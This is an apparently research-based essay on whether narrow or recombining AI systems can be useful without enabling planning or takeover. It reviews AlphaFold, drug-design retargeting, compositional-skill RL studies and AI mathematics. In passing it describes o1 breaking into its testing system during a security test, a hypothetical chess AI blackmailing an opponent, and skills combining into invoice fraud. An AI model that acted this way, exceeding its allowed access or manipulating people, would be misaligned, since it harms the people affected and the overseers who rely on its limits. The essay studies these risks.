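Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. Many such patterns mean nothing to anyone, so the researchers kept only those they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this version on positions that illustrated a pattern, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded patterns that human games could account for.

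Four of the world's top grandmasters then took part in a three-round study. They first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. It is modest evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero's ideas, though AlphaZero almost certainly has ideas worth learning. In Boden's terms, AlphaZero's creativity is exploratory because the rules of chess stay the same.

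AlphaZero shows that a planner can be creative without understanding the wider world. But its method needs exact rules and a clear winner so that it can practise millions of times using only computing power, and nobody can practise treating patients or running companies that way.

### Useful prediction without planning

AlphaFold produces valuable scientific results without planning anything. Biologists give it a protein's sequence of amino acids, and it predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. Jumper and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) how they trained it, mostly on shapes that laboratories had already measured. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction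 is likely to be.

In a blind competition in 2020, many of AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its makers have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Much of this may be interpolation in the loose sense, but it is very useful. A problem can be very hard for people without requiring the AI that solves it to make a new plan.

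People can nevertheless use a predictor like AlphaFold to design new proteins. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko and colleagues started with random amino acid sequences and an earlier structure-prediction network. They changed the sequences a little at a time, favoring changes that made the network predict a more definite shape. They made 129 of the proteins in the laboratory, and 27 behaved as if they had folded as predicted. Adding a simple search turned the predictor into a designer, just as extra software could turn Scientist AI into a planner, although this designer was limited to proteins.

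### Baker's two conditions

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Garrett Baker proposed a test for when people can safely use an AI on a problem. They must be able either to specify their goal completely in the environment the AI can model, or to verify that its suggested actions would have no disastrous effects without carrying them out.

An ordinary chess program meets the first condition, but a general AI with the same task might not. Martin Randall, another commenter, imagines such an AI telling a player to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes the player knows about his affair and tries to lose gracefully.

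Baker doubts that limiting the AI's thinking time would solve this. If the limit is very strict, the AI might hand the job to another powerful system. If it is loose, the AI might find a winning line and then use its spare time to stop the opponent from playing properly. Baker therefore adds that a narrow AI must be unable to infer that a larger world exists, but says that these claims are almost certainly overconfident.

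| Task | Can people fully specify the goal in the system's world? | Can people check the output before acting on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, the rules define a win | Yes, for safety, since a legal move does no harm off the board |
| Protein structure | Yes, the goal is to match the protein's real shape | Yes, a laboratory can measure the shape |
| Drug design | Partly, since no score covers everything that matters to a patient | Partly, since some side effects appear only in people |
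| Running a company | No, the goal depends on laws, ethics and many people's interests | No, the effects depend on how customers and rivals respond |

Baker's test is stricter than necessary for preventing a takeover. Suppose a drug-design program models only molecules, and its score leaves out a rare form of liver damage. Its goal is wrong, so it might propose a drug that hurts people. But because it doesn't model people, it can't hide the danger from its makers or resist when they withdraw the drug. Baker partly allows for this by saying that the goal can be incomplete if people don't care much about the environment the AI can model.

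Running a company meets neither condition, and there is no obvious way to narrow the job so that it would. A program could set prices or manage stock, but the person in charge has to deal with whatever comes up.

### When someone reverses the goal

Baker's conditions concern unintended harm. They don't help if someone fully specifies a harmful goal, as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated.

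Researchers used software that proposed new molecules and scored them. A molecule normally gained points if it seemed likely to act on a disease and lost points if it seemed toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that hadn't been in its training data, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

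Nobody made any of these molecules, and a high score doesn't prove that a molecule is toxic. Anyone who wanted to use one would also have to produce and deliver it, and the software could do neither. The experiment therefore produced an important part of a harmful plan, but not all of it.

It is nevertheless a clear case of retargeting. The software had to identify toxic molecules to avoid them, and the same ability let it search for them. Without that ability, it would have been worse at designing safe drugs. The case closely fits Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, even though the software had no general intelligence.

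The effect of reversing a system's objective depends heavily on the field. AlphaZero would become very good at losing at chess, while a weather forecaster has no obvious reversed version. Confining a system to one field can prevent it from planning a takeover by itself, but it prevents misuse only if the field contains nothing dangerous, and medicine, the field that advocates mention most often, contains quite a lot that is dangerous.

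### Whether research can stay in one field

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis rejects the idea of a general intelligence that specializes in one safe field. Engineering is an even worse candidate than mathematics, because engineering problems are about the physical world. An AI that solves them needs both knowledge of that world and the ability to learn how it works. Ruthenis concludes that an AI specialized for alignment research would either contribute nothing new or be an existential threat.

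Self-driving cars provide some support for this. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task, and that fairly small AI systems can do it with reasonable reliability. But achieving the last bit of reliability requires extensive knowledge of the world. A car may have to understand a police officer's gestures, or guess that a child will follow a ball into the road. Medical research has similar problems. A contaminated sample, a careless supplier or patients who stop taking their pills can cause a promising experiment to fail.

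AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very useful in an open field. Biology has no clear boundary, but people found a clearly bounded problem within it, predicting protein structures. They had spent decades collecting known structures, and they could score a prediction by comparing it with a measurement. AlphaFold didn't need information about laboratories or careers in biology.

People still have to decide which problems are worth separating out and what to do with the answers. That is often the most creative part of research, and it moves only as fast as they do. Narrow AI may be excellent for someone who can wait 20 years for a cure, but much less attractive to someone who wants alignment research to keep up with AI companies. Alignment also has no equivalent of the known protein structures AlphaFold was trained on, since there are no examples of superhuman AI that people know to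 be aligned.

#### The reply to medicine-only AI

Yudkowsky's objection to medical AI has an exception. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an essay for *Time*, he called for an end to large training runs but said he might permit AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it did not learn from internet text or become capable enough to talk or plan. He would give up this exception if it complicated a ban.

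In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect more capable systems to go beyond such limits. Like Barnett and Gillen, they argue that an AI that learns to succeed at hard tasks also learns to get around obstacles. One of their examples is a computer security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve a secret file from a server. The server had failed to start because of a mistake by the testers, so o1 found another way into the testing system, started the server and made it return the file.

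Applied to medicine, their argument is that an AI able to do all the research needed to cure a disease would learn the same persistence, which isn't specific to biology. This is a good argument against expecting a system that runs a whole research program to stay narrow. It applies much less to AlphaFold, which makes one prediction and stops. Also, o1 is a general model that had already learned a lot about computers, so its example doesn't show that a model trained only on molecules would learn to get around its developers.

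Yudkowsky and Aguirre therefore agree more than they seem to. Both would tolerate a system with knowledge of biology that can't make plans in the wider world, but worry about a general AI that companies apply to medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system is one such general AI.

Aguirre also suggests a compromise in which developers spend about half of a fixed computing budget on general training and the other half on one field. The resulting system would be superhuman in that field and have nearly human general intelligence, which should help it with unexpected problems. But this gives up most of the protection that narrowness provides, because the system could use its general intelligence to make plans that draw on its superhuman skill.

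### What narrow systems have done

Besides board games and protein structures, narrow systems have done well at weather forecasting. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from about four decades of weather records. Lam and colleagues reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) that it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

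Narrow systems have also found promising drugs. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules they had tested against a common bacterium. The network then picked out halicin, which other researchers had once investigated as a diabetes treatment. Halicin differs in structure from standard antibiotics, and it cleared infections in mice. People chose the problem, ran the tests and decided which suggestions to follow up.

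In each of these cases, the developers had a large set of examples or a perfect simulator, and a computer could score the answers. Narrow systems have done much less where these are missing. They haven't taken a cure for a disease from first idea to approval without people directing the work, run a business in a competitive market, or worked out how to align a more capable AI. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, recent solutions to famous open problems have come mostly from general models.

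## Experiments on combining known skills in new ways

Few problems come with the examples or simulators that narrow systems rely on, so a general system has to combine separately learned skills in new ways. Researchers study this ability with small artificial tasks because they can know exactly which combinations the model's training data included. If the ability comes in degrees, a system might combine skills well enough to be useful but not well enough to be dangerous.

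### Jump twice and turn left

The debate was already under way in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both sentences use the same parts. They doubted that neural networks could explain this unless the networks simply implemented a program that manipulates symbols.

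In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a test of the argument called SCAN. A network reads a simple command and must output the matching actions. For "jump twice and turn left", the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. Networks of the time did almost perfectly on new commands that resembled their training examples. But if "jump" had appeared in training only by itself, they failed on nearly every longer command containing it, even though they could handle "walk twice" and "run twice". They also did badly on commands that required more actions than any training example.

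Lake and Baroni largely solved the problem with "jump" in 2023 by training a network on a long series of small made-up languages, each of which gave the words new meanings. Because memorizing the meanings was useless, the network had to learn to work out new combinations from a few examples, which researchers call meta-learning. The network then combined new words about as systematically as people did in the same test, but it still failed on sequences longer than its training examples.

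The failures of 2018 therefore came partly from how people trained the networks. Longer outputs are still a problem, at least for fairly small language models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on worked SCAN examples. It correctly handled 69% of new combinations with "turn left", but only 12% of commands that needed longer outputs than it had trained on.

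### 41 billion combinations

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 skills. There are 499,500 ways to choose two of them, and a large training set could easily contain an example of every pair. There are about 166 million sets of three. The number of sets of four is

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 41,417,124,750.

If a billion training examples each used a different set of four skills, they would cover only 2.4% of the possible sets. A model that can handle a set picked at random has almost certainly never seen that set, so it must be recombining skills. Most sets aren't useful, since few tasks need knitting, tax law, French verbs and chess openings together. But if only one in a thousand is useful, there are still 41 million useful sets.

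The order of the skills often matters, and a task can use the same skill twice. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) notes that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody can train a model on each one from scratch. The only practical approach is to teach a model the basic skills and a general way to combine them.

Variety seems to help models learn that general way. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained image generators on only part of a grid of possible combinations. Every individual value appeared in the training set, so the tests measured only how the models handled new combinations. The number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of images.

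### Learning the parts is not enough

A model can master two skills and still be unable to use them together. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with computer-generated mathematics problems based on 40 templates. It sorted the problems using narrower versions of Boden's three kinds of creativity. An exploratory problem was a harder version of a familiar one, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one. A compositional problem needed two skills the model had practised separately. A transformative problem looked familiar, but the familiar method failed or took far too long.

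Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL, using 1,000 problems for each kind of test. The exploratory results were often good. On logic puzzles, which the original model solved about 30% of the time, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. Accuracy on geometry problems rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty but by only 8 on harder ones.

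The results on combined skills were much weaker. Training raised the model's score on one skill, working with rotated polygons, from 13% to over 80%, but most scores on combined problems rose by about 6 points or less. The model learned to find greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials, but made no progress on problems that required both. Some pairs of skills gained up to 15 points, but those gains shrank when the researchers swapped either skill for a similar one.

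Scores on the transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. In one case, the original model had solved 70% of some unusual matrix problems, and practice with the standard method cut this by 30 points. The model had apparently become more likely to use a method that didn't work.

The training behind these results never rewarded the model for combining skills, so the results may not show a firm boundary between doing familiar things better and doing new things, as they seem to. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much rewarding combination matters, using operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. One model was trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another was trained on sequences, such as inserting a number, deleting another,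 then inserting a third. Both were trained for the same number of steps.

Practice with single operations made the model better at those operations but did little for sequences, while practice with sequences improved both. The difference was largest for tasks in which a calculation splits into branches that later rejoin. On these tasks, the model that had practised single operations did them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. A small trial in which models called software tools showed the same pattern.

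Robots have a similar problem. A robot might be shown how to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, then told to put the yellow cube on the green plate. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found that current robot models often fail at such combinations. One cause is that a model can learn to guess its task from the camera image and largely ignore the instruction. During training, the researchers paired the same images with changed instructions and used existing demonstrations of each skill to teach the right response. This improved performance on new combinations for three models in simulation and one on a real robot, without any demonstrations of those combinations. The robots already had the component skills, but ordinary training hadn't taught them to use the skills independently.

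### What rewards add

An experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) largely explains OMEGA's poor results on combined problems. The researchers made up 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles every letter, then func_16(func_15(abc)) is ccbbaa. Because the functions were new and their names didn't describe what they did, the model couldn't have learned the answers from the internet.

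A model with 8 billion parameters first learned all 25 functions separately. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups. They used RL to train the model on combinations of functions from one group, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on combinations from the other.

RL on single functions gave about 90% accuracy on single functions, less than 25% on nested pairs, and almost zero on anything longer. RL on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although training had never included more than two. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, was less effective. Using the model's own correct solutions to the same pairs, it reached only 15% accuracy on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three nested functions.

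The model had never practised combining any of the functions in the test. It had apparently learned something about combining functions in general, which worked on any function it knew. It also got better at a number game after training only on strings, provided it already had the basic skills for the game.

#### A possible mechanism

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation. A worked solution contains skills, such as adding or substituting, and "routing", which means choosing which earlier result to use next. Worked examples show both, but usually in the same arrangement, so a model can copy them without learning where one piece ends and another begins. In RL, the model produces many different attempts, and comparing the successes with the failures separates the pieces that matter from those that just happened to appear together.

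This works only if the model already makes the useful choice occasionally. Let *p* be the share of attempts that include some useful step, *r*₁ the success rate with that step, and *r*₀ the success rate without it. Among successful attempts, the share that include the step is

*p* *r*₁ / (*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀).

Suppose the model takes the step in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds half the time with it but only 5% of the time without it. The step then appears in about 9% of the successful attempts. If training made the model's next attempts resemble its successes, the share would go from 1% to 9% in one round, then to 50% and then to 91%. Real training changes the model more gradually, but a rare choice can still become common quickly if it makes success much more likely. If the probability of taking the step is zero, it stays at zero. If it is one in a billion, a million attempts will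 almost certainly never include the step, so there is nothing to reward.

A model needs the component skills first, because without them it will hardly ever find a correct combination by chance. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* with thousands of invented biographies. The model had to answer questions such as what job the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor has, using some facts it had memorized in training and others given in the question.

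A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on memory and reading separately answered only 28% of questions that combined familiar relations in new ways. It improved greatly after RL on the combined task. A model that started with supervised fine-tuning on the combined task gained almost nothing from the same kind of RL. When the researchers left out either component skill, RL no longer produced good results across all the tests.

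Cheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the combined task. It scored 90% on familiar patterns, 76% on new combinations of familiar relations, and only 18% on the hardest questions, which involved relations, such as "advisor", that had never appeared in any training question. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches rote memorization, but that overstates the result, because the model could recombine familiar relations quite well. RL was most valuable for going beyond the relations that the model had practised.

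#### Creating or amplifying

Researchers still disagree about whether RL creates the ability to combine skills or amplifies something the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with chains of small arithmetic problems, where each answer feeds into the next. RL taught the model to handle chains of three to five parts when the worked examples included some two-part chains, but it brought no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model could do every part. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

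Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found an even smaller role for RL. They trained models to write short programs. A handful of worked examples that allowed no shortcut taught the models to combine skills, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. RL preserved the ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations. By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes RL turning weak components into reliable procedures that the model reuses. Some of these merge a chain of steps into one, and others do several independent steps at once. That paper also found that earlier training had to have organized the basic operations into procedures, because knowing the operations alone wasn't enough.

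Fu and Liu have some of the clearest evidence for amplification. They compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on SCAN and three tests of turning sentences into formal expressions, and RL did better on all four. On the long SCAN commands, RL raised the share of correct first answers from 11% to between 19% and 24%, depending on the reward. But when each model got ten tries, the share of commands with at least one correct answer was about 24% with or without RL. The model could already produce the correct answers without RL, and RL mainly made it more likely to give them first. Without RL, the model's mistakes contained more of the fragments common in its training data.

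| Study | What the model learned before RL | What RL added |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics | General training, then RL on separate skills only | Little on combined problems |
| Yuan and colleagues, string functions | Single functions | Much longer combinations, if RL included pairs |
| Cheng and colleagues, biographies | Both component skills | Large gains on combined questions |
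| Cheng and colleagues, biographies | The combined task directly | Almost nothing |
| *Select and Improve*, arithmetic chains | Single problems and two-part chains | Chains of three to five parts |
| *Select and Improve*, arithmetic chains | Single problems only | Nothing |
| Ma and Anand, short programs | Combinations without shortcuts | No longer combinations |
| Fu and Liu, SCAN and similar tests | Worked examples of combinations | Better first answers, but few new ones within ten tries |

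If RL can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, models that began with different habits would respond differently to the same rewards, which would resolve much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues argue that RL seems only to amplify existing abilities when researchers test it on problems that the model could already solve in a few tries. On their harder problems, the original model almost never succeeded, even with many tries, and RL made a large difference. This doesn't rule out amplification, because it is hard to distinguish creating an ability from amplifying one that appears once in ten thousand tries.

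The distinction matters for safety testing. If RL only amplifies abilities a model already has, developers could sample the model thousands of times before RL to get some idea of what it might learn to do. They would still have to know which ability to look for, and it might appear only once in ten thousand attempts. If RL creates combinations that the model would never have produced before, this test would miss them.

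### Finding a combination

In the string experiment, the question specified which functions to use and in what order. A planner has to work that out, and the number game Countdown comes closer to requiring this. Players must reach a target number using each of a few given numbers once. For example, they can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. They sorted the solutions by pattern, ignoring the numbers, so 9/3 + 1 and 8/4 + 5 both count as A/B + C. They balanced the training puzzles across patterns because the usual way of generating puzzles produces far too many simple sums.

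To test for new combinations, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from the training puzzles. Before RL, the model could write these expressions but hardly ever did so where they solved the puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts as the training used. After RL on the other patterns, it began to use the removed ones correctly, mastering A/B + C first and then the four-number patterns. RL had mostly taught the model when a pattern was useful, and this carried over to patterns it had never been rewarded for using.

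The models also solved longer puzzles than they had trained on. With 32 tries per puzzle, the smallest model solved 94% of puzzles with four numbers, 68% with five and 41% with six. The largest solved 98%, 75% and 45%. Models usually produced a new pattern at least once long before they could use it reliably.

#### Which structures come first

Length wasn't the best guide to how hard a pattern was for a model. Park and colleagues found that models learned balanced patterns first, such as (A + B) × (C − D), where each half is its own small problem. Unbalanced patterns took longer, and the hardest were those with the complicated part at the end. For example, the way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3). A model writing this from left to right has to start dividing 8 before it writes the part that makes the division useful.

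Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck". Among the smallest model's answers that ended with a division, 88% were right for balanced patterns, 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came last. They regard the bottleneck as a fundamental barrier for models that write one token at a time, but it was much weaker in their largest model, which scored 91%, 83% and 80%. For subtraction, the largest model did slightly better when the complicated part came last than when it came first. The bottleneck also didn't appear with supervised fine-tuning. It therefore looks more like a difficulty of RL in small models than a permanent limit.

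The researchers found a hint of the same pattern in formal mathematics. Some steps split a proof into two parts, and in 35% of the examples used to train one theorem prover, the second part was heavier. After RL, this was true of 29% of the proofs the prover wrote for the same problems. This evidence is weak because the researchers couldn't get the version of the prover from just before RL, so they compared the post-RL prover with its training examples instead.

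The bottleneck matters for safety because looking ahead is central to planning. A model that combines skills easily but looks ahead poorly would be a fairly good candidate for a middle ground. It could carry out a sequence it was given, or build one from two simple parts, but would struggle with a plan whose first step makes sense only because of what comes much later. The results for the larger model suggest that developers couldn't rely on this weakness lasting.

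### Why long combinations fail

Some failures are just accumulated mistakes. He and colleagues proved a bound on how often a model fails at a combined task, given how often it errs on single steps:

probability of failure ≤ *C* × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in practice, and *C* measures how well that practice covers the situations that arise in the combined task. *C* is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the expected number of times a situation comes up in the task to its share of the practice. If practice matches the task perfectly, *C* equals the number of steps, so with 30 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 30%, close to the 26% that independent mistakes would give.

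Poor coverage makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a situation makes up 5% of the steps in a 30-step task but only 0.1% of practice. It comes up 1.5 times per task on average, so *C* is at least 1,500, and the bound is useless even with an error rate of 1%. Switching between skills creates situations like this because the output of one skill becomes an unusual input for another. Tasks with branches can be even worse because they present choices that never arise in single-step practice.

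The bound also helps explain why practice with whole tasks improves the parts. A model generally has to get the first step right to get the whole task right, so a low failure rate on the whole task implies a low error rate on that step.

The string experiment fits this account. After RL on pairs of functions, the model solved 64% of new pairs, as expected if it got each function right 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent. At that rate it should have solved 51% of the combinations of three, but it solved only 27%. Longer combinations were therefore harder for some reason beyond the chance of a mistake on each function.

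Missing skills are a separate limit, because learning to combine skills doesn't provide the skills themselves. He and colleagues tested the model that had practised sequences on tasks that also needed skills outside its practice, such as working in several dimensions or turning an everyday story into a formal problem. It improved only modestly on these tasks.

### What kind of continuum

These experiments favour Ngo's continuous spectrum over Ruthenis's claim that general intelligence is all or nothing. Models combine two things before they combine four, use new patterns occasionally before they use them reliably, and get worse gradually as problems get longer. None of the studies found a point at which a model suddenly became able to combine everything it knew.

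More training moves models along this range. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary problems by linking pairs so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, which weren't in the training data, an 8-billion-parameter model got 74% right, compared with 46% after RL on the original, unlinked problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. So the effect extends beyond made-up functions and very small models.

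But the continuum is mainly one of length and reliability, not range of subjects. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model only for combining one group of functions, and it learned to combine another group as well, much like the example of the red and blue cars. So ability can increase smoothly even if the pessimists are right that training finds general methods. If there is a middle ground among recombiners, it probably consists of systems that can manage only short or simple combinations of any kind, rather than systems that can combine only harmless things.

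RL hardly helped the model find a new method for OMEGA's transformative problems, but this may not mark a clearer boundary between interpolation and novel planning. The results came from a small model in 2025 after brief training, and larger systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The problems also tested for methods that were new to the model, but a plan made of familiar steps can do plenty of harm.

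### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

An AI office assistant might be able to write polite letters, imitate a colleague's style, work out who approves payments and fill in invoices. These skills are useful and innocent individually, but together they are enough for invoice fraud. The assistant's developers could delete every description of fraud from its training data without affecting any of the four skills.

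Such a deletion would do little because there are so many combinations. If one in a million of the 41 billion sets of four is harmful, there are about 41,000 harmful sets. If developers found examples of 1,000 of these in the training data and deleted them all, about 40,000 harmful sets would remain that never had an example to delete. Developers also couldn't check every set in advance, since a team checking a million a day would need 113 years.

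Removing a skill is more effective than removing examples, but it also takes away more useful abilities. Each of the 1,000 skills belongs to 166 million sets of four, and an assistant that couldn't write polite letters would lose every set that includes that skill. Removing a skill is worthwhile only if the harmful combinations share one that is rarely needed for useful work. That may be true of a few specialized kinds of knowledge, but it clearly isn't true of writing letters and invoices.

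None of these experiments involved a harmful task, so the danger is an inference from how models combine strings, numbers and invented facts. There are also reasons to think harmful combinations would be harder. RL needs a reward, and developers don't reward fraud. Kong and colleagues found that when they left a skill out of RL, the model became worse at combining it, and that practising the skill alone didn't help but practising combinations that included it did. Developers might therefore get some protection by never rewarding combinations that involve a risky skill, though only partial protection, since the model in the string experiment combined functions that had never been part of a rewarded combination.

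The protection would also be easy to undo. RL on pairs of harmless functions raised a model's score on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Anyone who can train a model could give it similar practice without using any harmful examples. A stable middle ground has to withstand modest changes like this, and a recombiner with the necessary parts probably wouldn't.

Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to train it, because people can do the part that is hardest for models. Choosing the right four skills out of 1,000 takes search and foresight, but carrying out a combination that someone else has chosen takes much less of both. A fraudster who already has a plan needs only an assistant that can follow it, or one that will do each part separately without being shown the rest.

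## What AI mathematics shows about novelty and danger

The experiments on combining skills used fairly small models and puzzles whose answers the researchers already knew. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has written, and a computer can reject a proof that only sounds convincing. The two sides also came closest to agreeing about mathematics. In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought AI might prove very hard theorems before it could cause a catastrophe. Between May and November 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

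### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points make eight such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

Erdős found that a finer grid gives points more neighbours one unit away. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, a point far from the edge has 12 such neighbours instead of four, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give even more, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

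In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong by showing that some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero and *n* can be as large as you like. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor of *n*^0.014 grows very slowly, but these arrangements eventually have more pairs than any grid of Erdős's kind with the same number of points.

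The points of an ordinary grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model used richer number systems, whose members form grids in many dimensions, and flattened those grids onto the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) say in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that one new ingredient was letting the number of dimensions grow without limit. Number theorists already had the theorems needed to show that suitable number systems exist.

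People gave the model very little direction. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor equipped with software for searching through proofs. It produced this proof in one go while staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, one researcher ran the model and two others checked its answer.

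#### New or recombined

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, thinks current models can have "original ingenious ideas". These views are compatible because nearly all the parts already existed, but nobody had combined them for this purpose.

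Another of the nine, Thomas Bloom, says that to find the construction, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough advanced number theory to finish the work. If one expert in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

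The third condition was especially demanding. Sawin explains that the obvious approach is to choose one richer number system and use larger and larger numbers from it. Any such system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and thought of using such a sequence, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" and made no progress.

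In the Countdown experiments, small models had trouble with expressions whose first step becomes useful only later. The unit distance proof depends on such a step, so larger models can evidently find them. Shankar reports that in its written reasoning, the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. This looks much more like search than filling in a template, although the outside experts saw only an edited version of that reasoning.

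Melanie Matchett Wood is less impressed. She believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also points out that the model's paper didn't credit closely related ideas in the literature, which is further evidence that the model was recombining them.

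#### Measuring novelty in hints

Timothy Gowers, another contributor, proposes a way to measure the difficulty of a proof. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits of information and the remaining work takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*,

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible series. Ten bits allow about a thousand series, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. Gowers would also count a surprising hint as longer than an expected one.

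For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Others would be to generalize Erdős's grid and to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the series of hints is fairly short. He thinks a related theorem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved without AI, would need a much longer series because their proof used several surprising ideas.

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős right. He spent that evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have taken a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He still bet that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions people couldn't explain away like this.

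His measure is only a sketch, but it is useful because it makes novelty a matter of degree. It could also apply to harmful plans. A system that persistently recombines known ideas could produce a harmful plan that needs only a few generic hints, even if the system could never invent a new science.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some evidence that the discovery wasn't a fluke. Its developers gave the same problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, inside software that coordinates many AI agents and passes on their partial results and failures. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The developers had an advantage in choosing the problem because they already knew that the conjecture was false. If Gemini couldn't have found the construction alone, then the software extended what the model could do, and a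 stable middle ground would have to hold even when such software is added.

### From counterexamples to proofs

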